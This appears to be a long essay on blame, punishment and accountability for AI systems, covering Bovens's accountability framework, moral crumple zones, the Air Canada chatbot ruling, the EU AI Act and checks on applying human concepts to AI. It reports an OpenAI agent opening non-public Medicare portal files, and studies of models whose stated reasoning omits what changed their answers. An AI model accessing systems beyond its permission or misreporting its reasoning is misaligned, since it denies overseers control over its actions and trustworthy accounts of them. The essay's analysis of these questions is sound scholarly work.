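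Showing that a system is a moral agent would be difficult. List describes two ways to build one. Engineers can program moral rules into it, which makes its behaviour easier to verify in advance, but nobody has managed to write down morality as a set of rules. Alternatively, they can train it on many examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but makes its behaviour harder to verify. Developers of language models rely mainly on training, so a regulator would have difficulty verifying their systems. For now, nearly every applicant would have to name a representative instead.

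The representative can accept liability in advance, but not blame. If a hotel manager signs a form in March agreeing to be liable for the pool agent, her signature alone does not put her at fault for burns in June. List's phrase "full transfer of responsibility" blurs this difference. In practice, his proposal would work today as compulsory insurance for dangerous uses of AI. Such insurance is valuable, but the case for it does not depend on comparing AI systems to companies.

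A reviewer of List's paper suggested that a company might owe damages when its AI system acts unreasonably in pursuit of the company's aims, even if the system cannot grasp a moral reason. This legal approach is close to the objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose.

### From companies to AI systems

List uses the comparison with companies to claim that an AI system could itself be to blame. He argues that if companies can bear responsibility, being human is not a requirement, and a machine could in principle meet the same conditions.

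Bhargava and Velasquez reply that companies are a poor model for AI systems because companies consist of people and act through them. Most of the reasons for and against blaming a company depend on this. For example, fining a company may lead its shareholders to supervise the board more closely, but an AI system has no shareholders. Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate the difference with a program that approves mortgages. If a racist programmer wrote it and later gave up his racist beliefs, the program would go on discriminating, whereas the members of a racist group who all gave up their beliefs would start removing the group's racist policies.

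The mortgage example supports the point, but it makes companies look easier to reform than they are. A bank's lending formula can keep discriminating for years after its staff have become fair-minded, because nobody remembers what the formula is for. The staff could change the formula once they noticed, but the programmer could change it too.

Bhargava and Velasquez's second argument is a dilemma. If the members who carried out a bad act are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, since it could only do what they made it do. They compare the company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that she has to commit a crime. If no member is to blame, that alone does not show that the company is. Suppose a mafia boss intends to murder a rival, but his toddler mistakes a loaded gun for a toy and shoots the man first. The boss is not guilty of this murder, because his intention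 did not bring about the death. Likewise, a company is to blame for a harm only if its bad intentions produced it in the right way.

The requirement in the mafia example is real and also applies to AI systems. An investigator would have to show that the pool agent kept the dose high because of its cost target, not because of a faulty valve. The neuroscientist argument is weaker. A person, too, can do only what her brain makes her do, but most philosophers do not think this always excuses her. List would say that a company acts through its members, who are not an outside force controlling it.

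Bhargava and Velasquez leave open the possibility that AI systems could be responsible. They think AI systems avoid one difficulty that companies face, because AI systems do not act through other agents. That was a fair description of most systems in 2019, but it does not fit a multi-agent system. If a manager agent passes on a harmful plan that its specialist agents wrote, the argument about excuses applies to the manager agent as well. People are also more involved than Bhargava and Velasquez allow, since someone chose the pool agent's cost target.

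Several writers on robots argue that courts could punish robots because they already punish companies, which are not human either. Bhargava and Velasquez's criticism succeeds against this argument. They accept that corporate personhood could be a precedent for making robots legal persons, but such a precedent is not evidence that a robot can grasp why an act is wrong. Their criticism does not refute List's more modest claim that responsibility does not require a human body.

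Peter Asaro, whom they also quote, uses the comparison mainly to discuss law. He thinks law is a good place to start because courts decide who must pay without first agreeing on what moral agency is. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016), he argues that the difficulty arises because AI systems can both behave in ways their makers cannot foresee and cause harm without being legal agents who answer for it. Unpredictability alone would be manageable if the law could hold someone liable for introducing it.

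Asaro finds problems with the existing remedies. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can claim the full amount from whichever responsible party has the most money. This would give manufacturers a reason to stop customers from modifying their products. The law holds people who keep tigers strictly liable but applies ordinary rules to keepers of domestic animals, and some writers have suggested dividing robots in the same way. But a robot that keeps learning may become dangerous without its owner knowing. Strict liability could also drive small firms out of useful kinds of work. Asaro also does not think that making the system a legal person, as the law does with companies, really solves the problem. It would raise the question of whether the person is one running copy of a program or all the copies together.

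### Punishing something with copies

An essay in Fortune (2015) quotes an old complaint by the English judge Edward Thurlow that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". It replies that punishment works by interfering with goals. A fine interferes with a company's pursuit of profit, and a robot with a goal would also have something to lose. One punishment in the essay's hypothetical is erasing the robot's memory.

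This is harder than the essay suggests because software can be copied. Suppose the same pool agent runs in 200 hotels and one copy burns some guests. Shutting down that copy protects only that hotel's guests, since the other 199 copies have the same weights and may do the same thing on the next hot day. Shutting down all 200 would be sensible, like recalling a faulty car, but it would be an odd punishment because 199 of them have not hurt anyone.

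Resetting the copy would be odder still. If the hotel erases the copy's stored notes, the copy has no record of what it did, so it could not regret the burns or learn from them. Human remorse involves seeing that one did wrong, feeling bad about it and wanting to make amends. The agent can write a moving apology right after the accident, but if its next run starts without the notes, the apology is no evidence of how it will behave.

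Retraining is the closest thing to reform, and it may work better than prison. The developer can change the weights so that all 200 copies lower the dose when guests complain. But the developer could have done this before anyone was hurt, and nobody would have called it punishment. Reforming a person is supposed to involve persuading her, and she can refuse. When retraining succeeds, the developer deserves credit for the improvement.

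Bhargava and Velasquez hold that blame is supposed to hurt whoever is blamed, and that current AI systems do not feel hurt. They ask what it would mean to punish a self-driving car that had killed someone, and whether one should give it a virus. They compare punishing the car to shooting arrows at the sky after a tornado. When a company is blamed, the company itself does not feel hurt either, but its shareholders do.

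The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing robots that engineers have built to respond to moral considerations, criticism and blame. Blaming such a robot would not be absurd if it changed how the robot weighed people's safety. *Robot Criminals* adds that convicting a robot need not excuse its makers or owners, and might help identify which of them are guilty. Both arguments are about robots that already meet demanding conditions, so they give no reason to punish the pool agent unless it can respond to criticism as criticism, and not only as more text in its input.

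### Moral reasons and moral language

List's test for moral agency is conversability, the ability to exchange reasons. Language models can discuss the ethics of burning hotel guests at length, but this is weak evidence of moral agency because they learned to do it from people's writing.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model trained on a thousand discussions of a famous dilemma may perform well on it by imitation, which the paper calls the facsimile problem. Unfamiliar cases are therefore better evidence of competence than famous ones.

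Experiments on wording give some reason for doubt. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice without changing the moral facts. These results concern particular models, and newer ones may be steadier. Still, the results show the need to check whether a model's decisions change with the morally important facts and stay the same when only the wording changes.

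A model's actions are better evidence than its answers, though it may act well in one setting and badly in another, as Shen and colleagues found when Claude Opus 4.1 worked alone and in a team. For the pool agent, the relevant evidence is whether it lowers the dose when that means missing its cost target.

The test for the purchasing agent, with one message about forced labour and one about a logo, would work here too. One guest could point out that a child has sensitive skin, and another could demand more chlorine, just as forcefully, because he likes the smell. A harder version would add a bad argument that sounds moral, which an agent that understands reasons should reject.

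Evidence from inside the model would help with the facsimile problem. Researchers can sometimes find and suppress a pattern of activations that represents a feature of the situation, such as someone being in pain. If the agent then stops lowering the dose, the representation was probably part of why it lowered the dose before. If the agent still writes about the guests' welfare but its decisions never depended on that representation, its moral language probably explains little of what it does.

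An AI system does not have to be perfect to pass these tests, because people also give in to pressure and change their moral judgements when the wording changes. Human pool attendants should therefore be given the same pairs of cases, since nobody excuses them from blame just for having uneven judgement.

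## Accountability and who must answer for what an AI system does

People can demand an explanation for a harm before anyone knows who, if anyone, is to blame. Suppose a city council wrongly refuses a grant to a woman who cannot pay her heating bill. She can ask why, and an ombudsman can make the council reply, even if every official involved acted reasonably. If an AI agent decides on the grants, somebody still has to reply, and the agent is poorly suited to do so.

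### The parts of an accountability relationship

Under Bovens's full definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The relationship is weaker if any of these parts is missing. A council that publishes an annual report explains itself to readers who cannot question it. A newspaper columnist can question the council and judge it harshly, but the council can ignore her. The word "may" means that consequences need only be possible. If the ombudsman accepts the council's explanation and orders nothing, the council has still given an account, because he could have ruled against it.

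The word "accountable" can also be used as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard for evaluating how officials behave, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A firm that advertises "accountable AI agents" may mean only that the agents readily explain what they do. That is closer to the virtue, and an agent can have it even if there is no forum to hold it to account.

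The table applies Bovens's mechanism to the grant decision. The council is the operator, and a separate company developed the model.

| Element | The AI agent | The council | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation to explain | None, though it will usually write an explanation on request | Owes one to the applicant and the ombudsman | Owes one to the council if their contract says so, and to regulators where a law does |
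| Questions | Answers at once, but perhaps inaccurately | Officials can testify and look things up | Can explain its training and tests, but often not a single decision |
| Judgement | Anyone can judge its output | The ombudsman or a court can find the refusal wrong | A regulator, a court or the council can find its work inadequate |
| Consequences | Someone can change or replace it | Must reconsider, may have to pay, and an official may lose her job | Fines, damages or a lost contract |

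Replacing a faulty agent is a repair, and it gives the agent no reason to explain itself honestly. People still find it natural to speak of accountable agents, perhaps because the agent's column has an entry in every row.

The applicant has no dealings with the developer, so her questions reach it through the council. Accountability then depends on a chain of relationships, which a contract can break. If the contract lets the developer keep its test results secret, the council cannot tell the ombudsman whether anyone has checked that the model reads payslips correctly.

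### Stated reasons and logs

If the ombudsman asks the agent why it refused the grant, the agent might write that the applicant's income was above the limit. That explanation could be accurate, or the model could have composed a plausible one afterwards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

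The reasoning that many models write before they answer, called a chain of thought, can be incomplete evidence of why they gave that answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%, so in most of these cases someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what changed the answer.

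Those models date from early 2025, and the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that models nearly always mentioned a hint when using it took several steps. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models follow instructions about the wording of their reasoning much less reliably than instructions about their final answers, so they would have trouble making their reasoning look better to a reader. A chain of thought is therefore probably good evidence of how a model did a long coding job, but weaker evidence of how it made a quick judgement, such as whether a payslip proves hardship.

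People misreport their reasons too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the right, and then praised its quality. But an ombudsman can check an official's account against documents and what her colleagues say, and the official risks her job if she lies.

The council can check an AI agent's explanation by repeating the decision many times with the original payslip and with a clearer copy. If the agent refuses with the original and approves with the clearer copy, the payslip's legibility affected the decision, even if the agent gave a different reason.

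This test requires a log of the application, the instructions and the model version. A good log also shows who approved the refusal and the order of events, so people can use it to expose a false account. Somebody has to set up such a log. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) point out in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that digital systems are not guaranteed to produce these records or protect them from alteration.

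Even a perfect log cannot justify a decision. It may show that the AI agent applied an income limit of €1,400 a month, but an official has to defend the choice of that limit and the decision to let software apply it.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result.

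Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its software had faults, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware safeguards and tested the machine badly. Nissenbaum named three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

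All four barriers could appear in the grant case. The developer trained the model, a contractor wrote the agent's instructions, a manager set a target for the number of decisions per day, and a caseworker approved the refusal. Each can truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened without the others. The developer can add that every model makes mistakes and that its licence excludes liability, and the caseworker can say that the system refused the grant.

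Bovens distinguishes four ways for a forum to assign accountability when many hands contributed to an outcome. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top on everyone's behalf, every member equally, or each member for their own contribution. The last is the fairest but needs the most information, some of which a log can supply. Holding the organisation to account needs the least, since the person affected does not have to find out which official or program made the mistake. But these strategies work best inside one organisation, and the people behind an AI agent often work for several companies with no common superior.

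### Blaming the nearest person

A forum that cannot work out how each of many people contributed to an accident may blame the person closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, the human operator protects the technological system by absorbing the blame, despite having had little control over what the system did.

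In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but did charge the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

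Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. The investigators concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and she could have braked. But Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one, and people's attention fails when they have to watch a machine that rarely needs help.

The council's caseworker could be in a worse position. If she must approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. Schmitz and Bryson argue that a person who answers for an AI system needs room for discretion and an aversion to punishment, and that people in a moral crumple zone have only the aversion. To give the caseworker real discretion, the council would have to let her see the payslips, spend longer on doubtful cases and overrule the agent without missing her target. The council could then recheck a random sample of her decisions. Her approval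 would be a formality if 5% of the refusals were wrong and she had overruled almost none.

### What courts and lawmakers have decided

The best-known ruling on who answers for a chatbot concerns a small sum. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's discount for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, customers could not claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to pay.

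In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

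The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other courts, and liability is easy to assign when a shop or bank runs its own chatbot. The case also shows that a company can be held liable with very little accountability. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Moffatt won without anyone explaining the mistake.

California has written a similar principle into law. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create a new right to compensation, so the injured person must still prove her case. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to the fault of another person or company, so the court still has to resolve the problem of many hands.

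The European Union's AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, including those that help public authorities decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The grant agent would probably count as high-risk.

| | Provider | Deployer |
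|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test the system, write technical documentation | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Records | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| During use | Monitor performance and report serious incidents to the authorities | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, and alert the provider and authorities to risks |

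The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. A company that breaches the duties in the table can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules clearly contain Bovens's elements, with national authorities as the main forum, but most of the arrangement is not yet in operation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Requiring overseers to have authority could reduce the number of moral crumple zones, provided inspectors check how much time and discretion the overseers really have.

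### The Australian Medicare files

A forum cannot act until it learns that something has happened. Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in California), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

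Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages to reconstruct who learned of the breach. The minister Katy Gallagher released the messages on 23 November, after a senator requested them.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team, which was reviewing earlier agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
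| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and informs the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 17 September | Gallagher's senior advisers |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | The public, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

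On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Sam Altman, the company's head, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and attributed the delay to OpenAI wanting to understand the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and so looked for technical contacts. He said the company would now notify those affected even when it did not fully understand an incident.

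The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. OpenAI could discover the incident because it had kept records, but almost two months passed before its staff documented it. The company said it was spending over US$500,000 a day using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

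The hearing had an actor, a forum, an explanation, questions and a judgement. Consequences for OpenAI are harder to find, apart from bad publicity and the cost of its own reforms. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The forum had also depended on the actor to disclose the breach. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged at the hearings that they could then choose whether to tell the government about such breaches.

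Albanese's government announced on 10 November that it would close this gap. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents quickly. Another idea is to make it a criminal offence for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. These plans are less definite than the headlines suggested. Under the recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government would only "consider" making reports mandatory.

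The government also had to answer for its own part, since its agency took a day and a half to notice the email and several more days to tell the responsible minister's office. The process for holding the government to account was weaker. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* put the prime minister's own department in charge of the review and included Services Australia in it, although the review also covered the government's response. The government has published the recommendations but not the full report, and Albanese cited national security as a reason for withholding it. Parliament obtained the emails only because a senator asked for them.

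### Assigning all responsibility to people and institutions

Nobody in Sydney suggested questioning the agent. Schmitz and Bryson defend that instinct as a general rule for public agencies. Their framework has three requirements:

1. Clear and just lines of human accountability cover every decision that involves AI.
2. The people who use a system can verify that it works correctly.
3. An agency introduces AI only where it does not damage either of two aims, carrying out the legislature's will and keeping the state stable over the long term.

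One argument about accountability starts from how bureaucracies control officials. An official gives up some freedom to follow her own convictions, and in return she carries little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This bargain works only because she has a lasting aversion to losing her job, rank or liberty. A designer can make an AI system respond to penalties, but an operator or a hacker can remove that response just as easily. On this view, deleting a harmful program therefore does not punish it.

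Schmitz and Bryson call a responsibility gap an "ethics sink" when people fail to notice it because they have mistaken the AI for a moral agent. If the council tells the woman that its agent considered her case and takes responsibility, the matter may look closed even though nobody has answered for it. In their view, ethics sinks come from decisions about the design of the technology and the institution, so an agency that allows one is negligent. They compare AI to the muscles and ligaments of an organisation, which add to what it can do without choosing its direction.

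The second requirement is the hardest to meet. Schmitz and Bryson say that officials can always check an AI system in this setting, because people can read both the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. For example, an official can check whether a program has correctly marked the points on which two documents disagree, but to be sure that it missed nothing, she must read both documents, which is the work it was supposed to save her. And the council needs statistics to discover that the grant agent refuses people with foreign payslips twice as often as others, because reading refusals one at a time would not reveal it.

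The framework is also a conceptual argument that nobody has yet tested in an agency, but its main conclusion does not depend on officials being able to check a system. If they cannot verify what it does, the first two requirements together imply that the agency should not use it for that decision, and that an official who uses it anyway is answerable for doing so.

### Identifiers, insurance and legal standing

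Some proposals give the AI system itself a more formal place in the process, the mildest being an identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest that each running copy of a system could carry an ID linked to information such as its incident history. If the agent on the Medicare portal had carried one that Services Australia could read, the agency would have known whom to contact. An identifier fits easily with Schmitz and Bryson's framework because, like a car's number plate, it leads back to a person or company. It is little help if someone removes it, and it would not have made anyone notice the agent in June.

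List's licensing proposal includes compulsory insurance, which could also add a kind of forum, since an insurer can question a firm about its safeguards, raise its premium or refuse cover. But an insurer answers to its shareholders and may prefer to settle a claim quietly, in which case the applicant would get her money without learning why the council had refused her.

The most far-reaching proposal is to give AI systems limited legal standing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting some advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and bring claims for damages. They mainly want to give such systems a reason to cooperate with people, but a system with property would also have something a court could take away. Bryson had already argued against legal personhood for AI in 2017, with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, because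 they feared that people would use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. For example, a firm could give its agent €1,000 and a risky job, and let the victims sue the agent. A legislature could prevent this by requiring adequate assets or insurance, but then a person or company would have to provide them.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want governments to treat certain advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that these systems are persons. They argue that rules for products or platforms overlook AI systems' power to allocate resources and shape what people know, often until it is too late to change the design. Schmitz and Bryson agree that AI is more than a simple tool, so the two sides disagree more about what to do than about the facts.

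Identifying where power lies could help a legislature decide which systems need a regulator. But an actor in Bovens's sense must be obliged to explain itself and able to face consequences, and calling an AI system a "societal actor" doesn't make it either. Even if an Australian committee had accepted the label, it would still have had to summon someone from OpenAI.

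## How to check whether a transferred concept still fits

The label "societal actor" fairly obviously does not make an AI system answerable to anyone. Most transferred concepts are harder to judge, because some of what they imply is true. Suppose a firm sells appointment software to dentists. One AI agent writes changes to the program, and a second reads each change and either approves it or sends it back. The firm's documentation contains the sentence "The reviewer agent is accountable for quality". An engineer can use four checks to decide how much of this sentence to believe.

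The definition check compares the system with the conditions that make up the concept. The level check identifies what fulfils the concept's function in a person, a group and an AI system. The measurement check examines test scores offered as evidence, and the intervention check changes part of the system to see whether its behaviour changes as the concept predicts. The definition has to come first because nobody can measure a thing before settling what it is (Sartori, 1970, *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*).

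### The definition check

The engineer needs a definition of the concept and a good knowledge of the system. She lists the definition's conditions and marks each as met, unmet or unknown, much as Hesse sorted the features of an analogy. She should mark a condition as met only if she can point to evidence, such as a software setting, a contract or a test result. The claim that the concept fits is doubtful if the system fails an essential condition.

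The reviewer agent fails the same parts of Bovens's definition of accountability as the agent that refused the heating grant. Engineers can question it and overrule its verdicts, but it has no obligation to explain them and faces no consequences for explaining them badly. "Quality" has to be recorded as unknown because the documentation doesn't specify whether it means few bugs, readable code or dentists' satisfaction with the software.

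The firm could respond by loosening the definition. Political scientists were doing this on a large scale when Sartori criticised them. Their concepts came from Western politics, and they now had far more countries to compare (about 80 in 1946 and soon, he expected, 150). The easiest course was to keep the old words and broaden their meanings. Sartori called this conceptual stretching, and complained that his colleagues were covering more cases only by saying less, and less precisely, about each one.

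His alternative was the ladder of abstraction. Mair (2008) describes climbing it as making a concept lighter so that it can travel farther. The researcher openly removes conditions from the concept and keeps track of which ones are left. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, use Max Weber's types of rule as an example. Patrimonial authority is a kind of traditional authority, which is a kind of authority, which is a kind of domination. Calling new cases "patrimonial" when they don't quite fit would be stretching, but a scholar can move up to "traditional" instead, which covers more cases and implies less about them.

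A ladder for the reviewer agent might look like this, with the most general concept at the top.

| Concept | What it requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on quality | Makes some difference to the product | Everything in the firm, including the office heating |
| Traceability | People can tell which results came from it | The spellchecker, the reviewer agent, the staff |
| Answering questions | It also gives relevant replies about its decisions | The reviewer agent, the staff |
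| Accountability | It also has to explain itself to a forum and may face consequences | The staff |

The reviewer agent belongs on the ladder's rung for answering questions. People who call an agent accountable often mean only that its results are traceable. Xian and colleagues compare several designs for agents that use software tools, and under "accountability" they list which agent's work could explain a failure. This is useful for repairs, but the spellchecker is accountable in that sense too. At the top of the ladder, the word "accountable" excludes nothing, which makes it what Sartori called a "no difference" category. A quick test is to ask what the firm would have to change for the agent to stop being accountable. If nobody can name anything, calling the agent accountable adds no information about it.

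Calling an agent "partly accountable" still assumes that accountability applies to it. Sartori pointed out that two things must share an attribute before one of them can have more of it. Degrees make sense for an agent's planning because an engineer can define and test it, but a score of three out of five for accountability is meaningless until someone specifies what the points are for.

Sartori's method can also be too strict. It assumes that all cases of a concept share some defining conditions, and Collier and Mahon show that when they don't, the method can delete every attribute. For example, six cases might each have five of six attributes, with each case lacking a different one. The cases plainly resemble one another, a pattern Collier and Mahon call family resemblance, a term they take from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Yet a researcher who adds the cases one at a time, deleting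 whatever each new case lacks, will have no attributes left after the sixth. "Organisation" may be a concept of this kind, which would explain why volunteers and emergency crews still count as organised even though they lack some features of an ordinary firm.

Other concepts have one full case and several partial ones. In the linguist George Lakoff's example, the full case of a mother is a woman who supplies half of a child's genes, gives birth to it, is married to its father and brings it up. A stepmother or a birth mother has only some of these features, and listeners can tell from "step" or "birth" that others are missing. The firm could similarly write that its agent has "record-keeping accountability", though the qualification is lost if a reader shortens the phrase to "accountability".

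Collier and Mahon also ask researchers to explain why a concept's attributes belong together. The attributes of accountability depend on one another. A forum's questions are effective partly because the actor can face consequences for a bad answer, so questioning is less effective when an agent faces none.

The definition check cannot show whether the engineer started from the right definition. Many firms use RACI charts, which record who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task, with one accountable person per task. A project manager thinking of such a chart may mean only that the reviewer agent has the last word on each change, which could easily be true. The engineer should therefore ask what the writer meant before she marks anything as unmet.

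### The level check

*The Structure and Function of Collective Constructs* (Morgeson and Hofmann, 1999) separates a concept's function, meaning its effects, from its structure, meaning the interactions that produce those effects. A concept can have the same function in a person and in a group even though its structure differs. For example, a nurse may remember that a patient is allergic to penicillin. A hospital ward remembers it if the night nurse tells the day nurse, and an AI system could keep it in a file. In all three cases, information learned earlier affects a later decision, but the nurse can forget it, the ward can lose it when someone skips the handover, and the AI system may never open the file.

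To check the fit, the engineer writes down what people rely on the concept for, then looks for whatever serves that purpose in the AI system. The claim is weaker if nothing does, or if something does but it isn't the thing the claim applies the concept to.

| What accountability for quality does | One human reviewer | A team of human reviewers | The reviewer agent's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason to take care | She could lose her job | Colleagues notice who lets faults through | No equivalent; any care comes from training and instructions |
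| Provides someone to question | She comes to the meeting | The team's leader comes | The agent replies, and staff check the reply |
| Stops a fault from recurring | She remembers it | The team changes its checklist | An engineer changes the prompt or adds a test |
| Compensates customers | Her employer pays | Their employer pays | The firm pays |

The last two rows show that the sentence has the wrong subject. An engineer prevents repeated faults in the agent's system, so this part of accountability belongs to an arrangement that includes her. Even when the reviewer was human, the firm, rather than the reviewer, provided compensation. If the firm transfers the whole concept of accountability to the agent, it assigns the agent a job that the firm has been doing.

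Political scientists have made similar judgements about equivalence. Collier and Mahon describe a comparison of political participation in five countries. Party membership meant much the same thing in four of them but something different in the United States, so the researchers counted involvement in election campaigns there instead. This was reasonable because they could explain why campaign work played the same part. Without such an explanation, someone determined to call the agent accountable can pick a function it performs, such as storing a reason for each verdict, and claim that this was the purpose of accountability. Writing down the functions of accountability before looking at the system makes this harder.

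The level check cannot show how far a similarity extends. A person's memory of a fault and a test that an engineer adds for it both stop that fault from recurring. But the person will often recognise a related fault too, whereas the test may catch only the one the engineer had in mind.

### The measurement check

The firm might defend its sentence with a score, such as the reviewer agent's result on a test of carefulness. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, stresses that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, so a test that is valid for people is not automatically valid for a language model. Lin also cites the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who hold the stricter view that a measure is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and changes in that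 attribute cause changes in the score.

To compare people with language models, the test must also relate to the trait in the same way in both populations. This is measurement invariance:

P(score | trait, population) = P(score | trait).

In words, once someone knows how careful a reviewer is, learning whether the reviewer is a person or a model should tell them nothing more about the likely score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain how researchers test this with a simple model of each answer:

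answer = *α* + *λ* × trait + noise.

Here *α* is the average answer when the trait is zero, and *λ*, the factor loading, is how much that average rises with each one-point increase in the trait. Suppose human reviewers rate their agreement with "I check my work thoroughly" from 1 to 5, and their average answer is 1 + 0.8 × carefulness, with carefulness running from 0 to 5. A reviewer with a carefulness of 4 will average 4.2. A language model that has learned to describe itself as helpful might also average 4.2 however carefully it works, so its *α* would be 4.2 and its *λ* zero. Its score would match the reviewer's but contain no information about its carefulness.

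Researchers cannot observe the trait directly, so they estimate the loadings from how answers to many questions vary together, first among people and then among models. If the loadings differ, the test does not work the same way in both groups. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) also requires equal starting points, or their equivalent for rating scales, before comparing the average scores of people and models.

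### Language models and questionnaires

Language models have done badly by these standards. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Sühr and colleagues found that models would agree both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. In people, answers to a good personality test also fall into groups, or factors, that correspond to traits. In *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables* (2025), Peereboom and colleagues could not find those groups in models' answers. According to Lin's summary, the factors they did find depended mostly on whether agreeing with a question raised or lowered the score.

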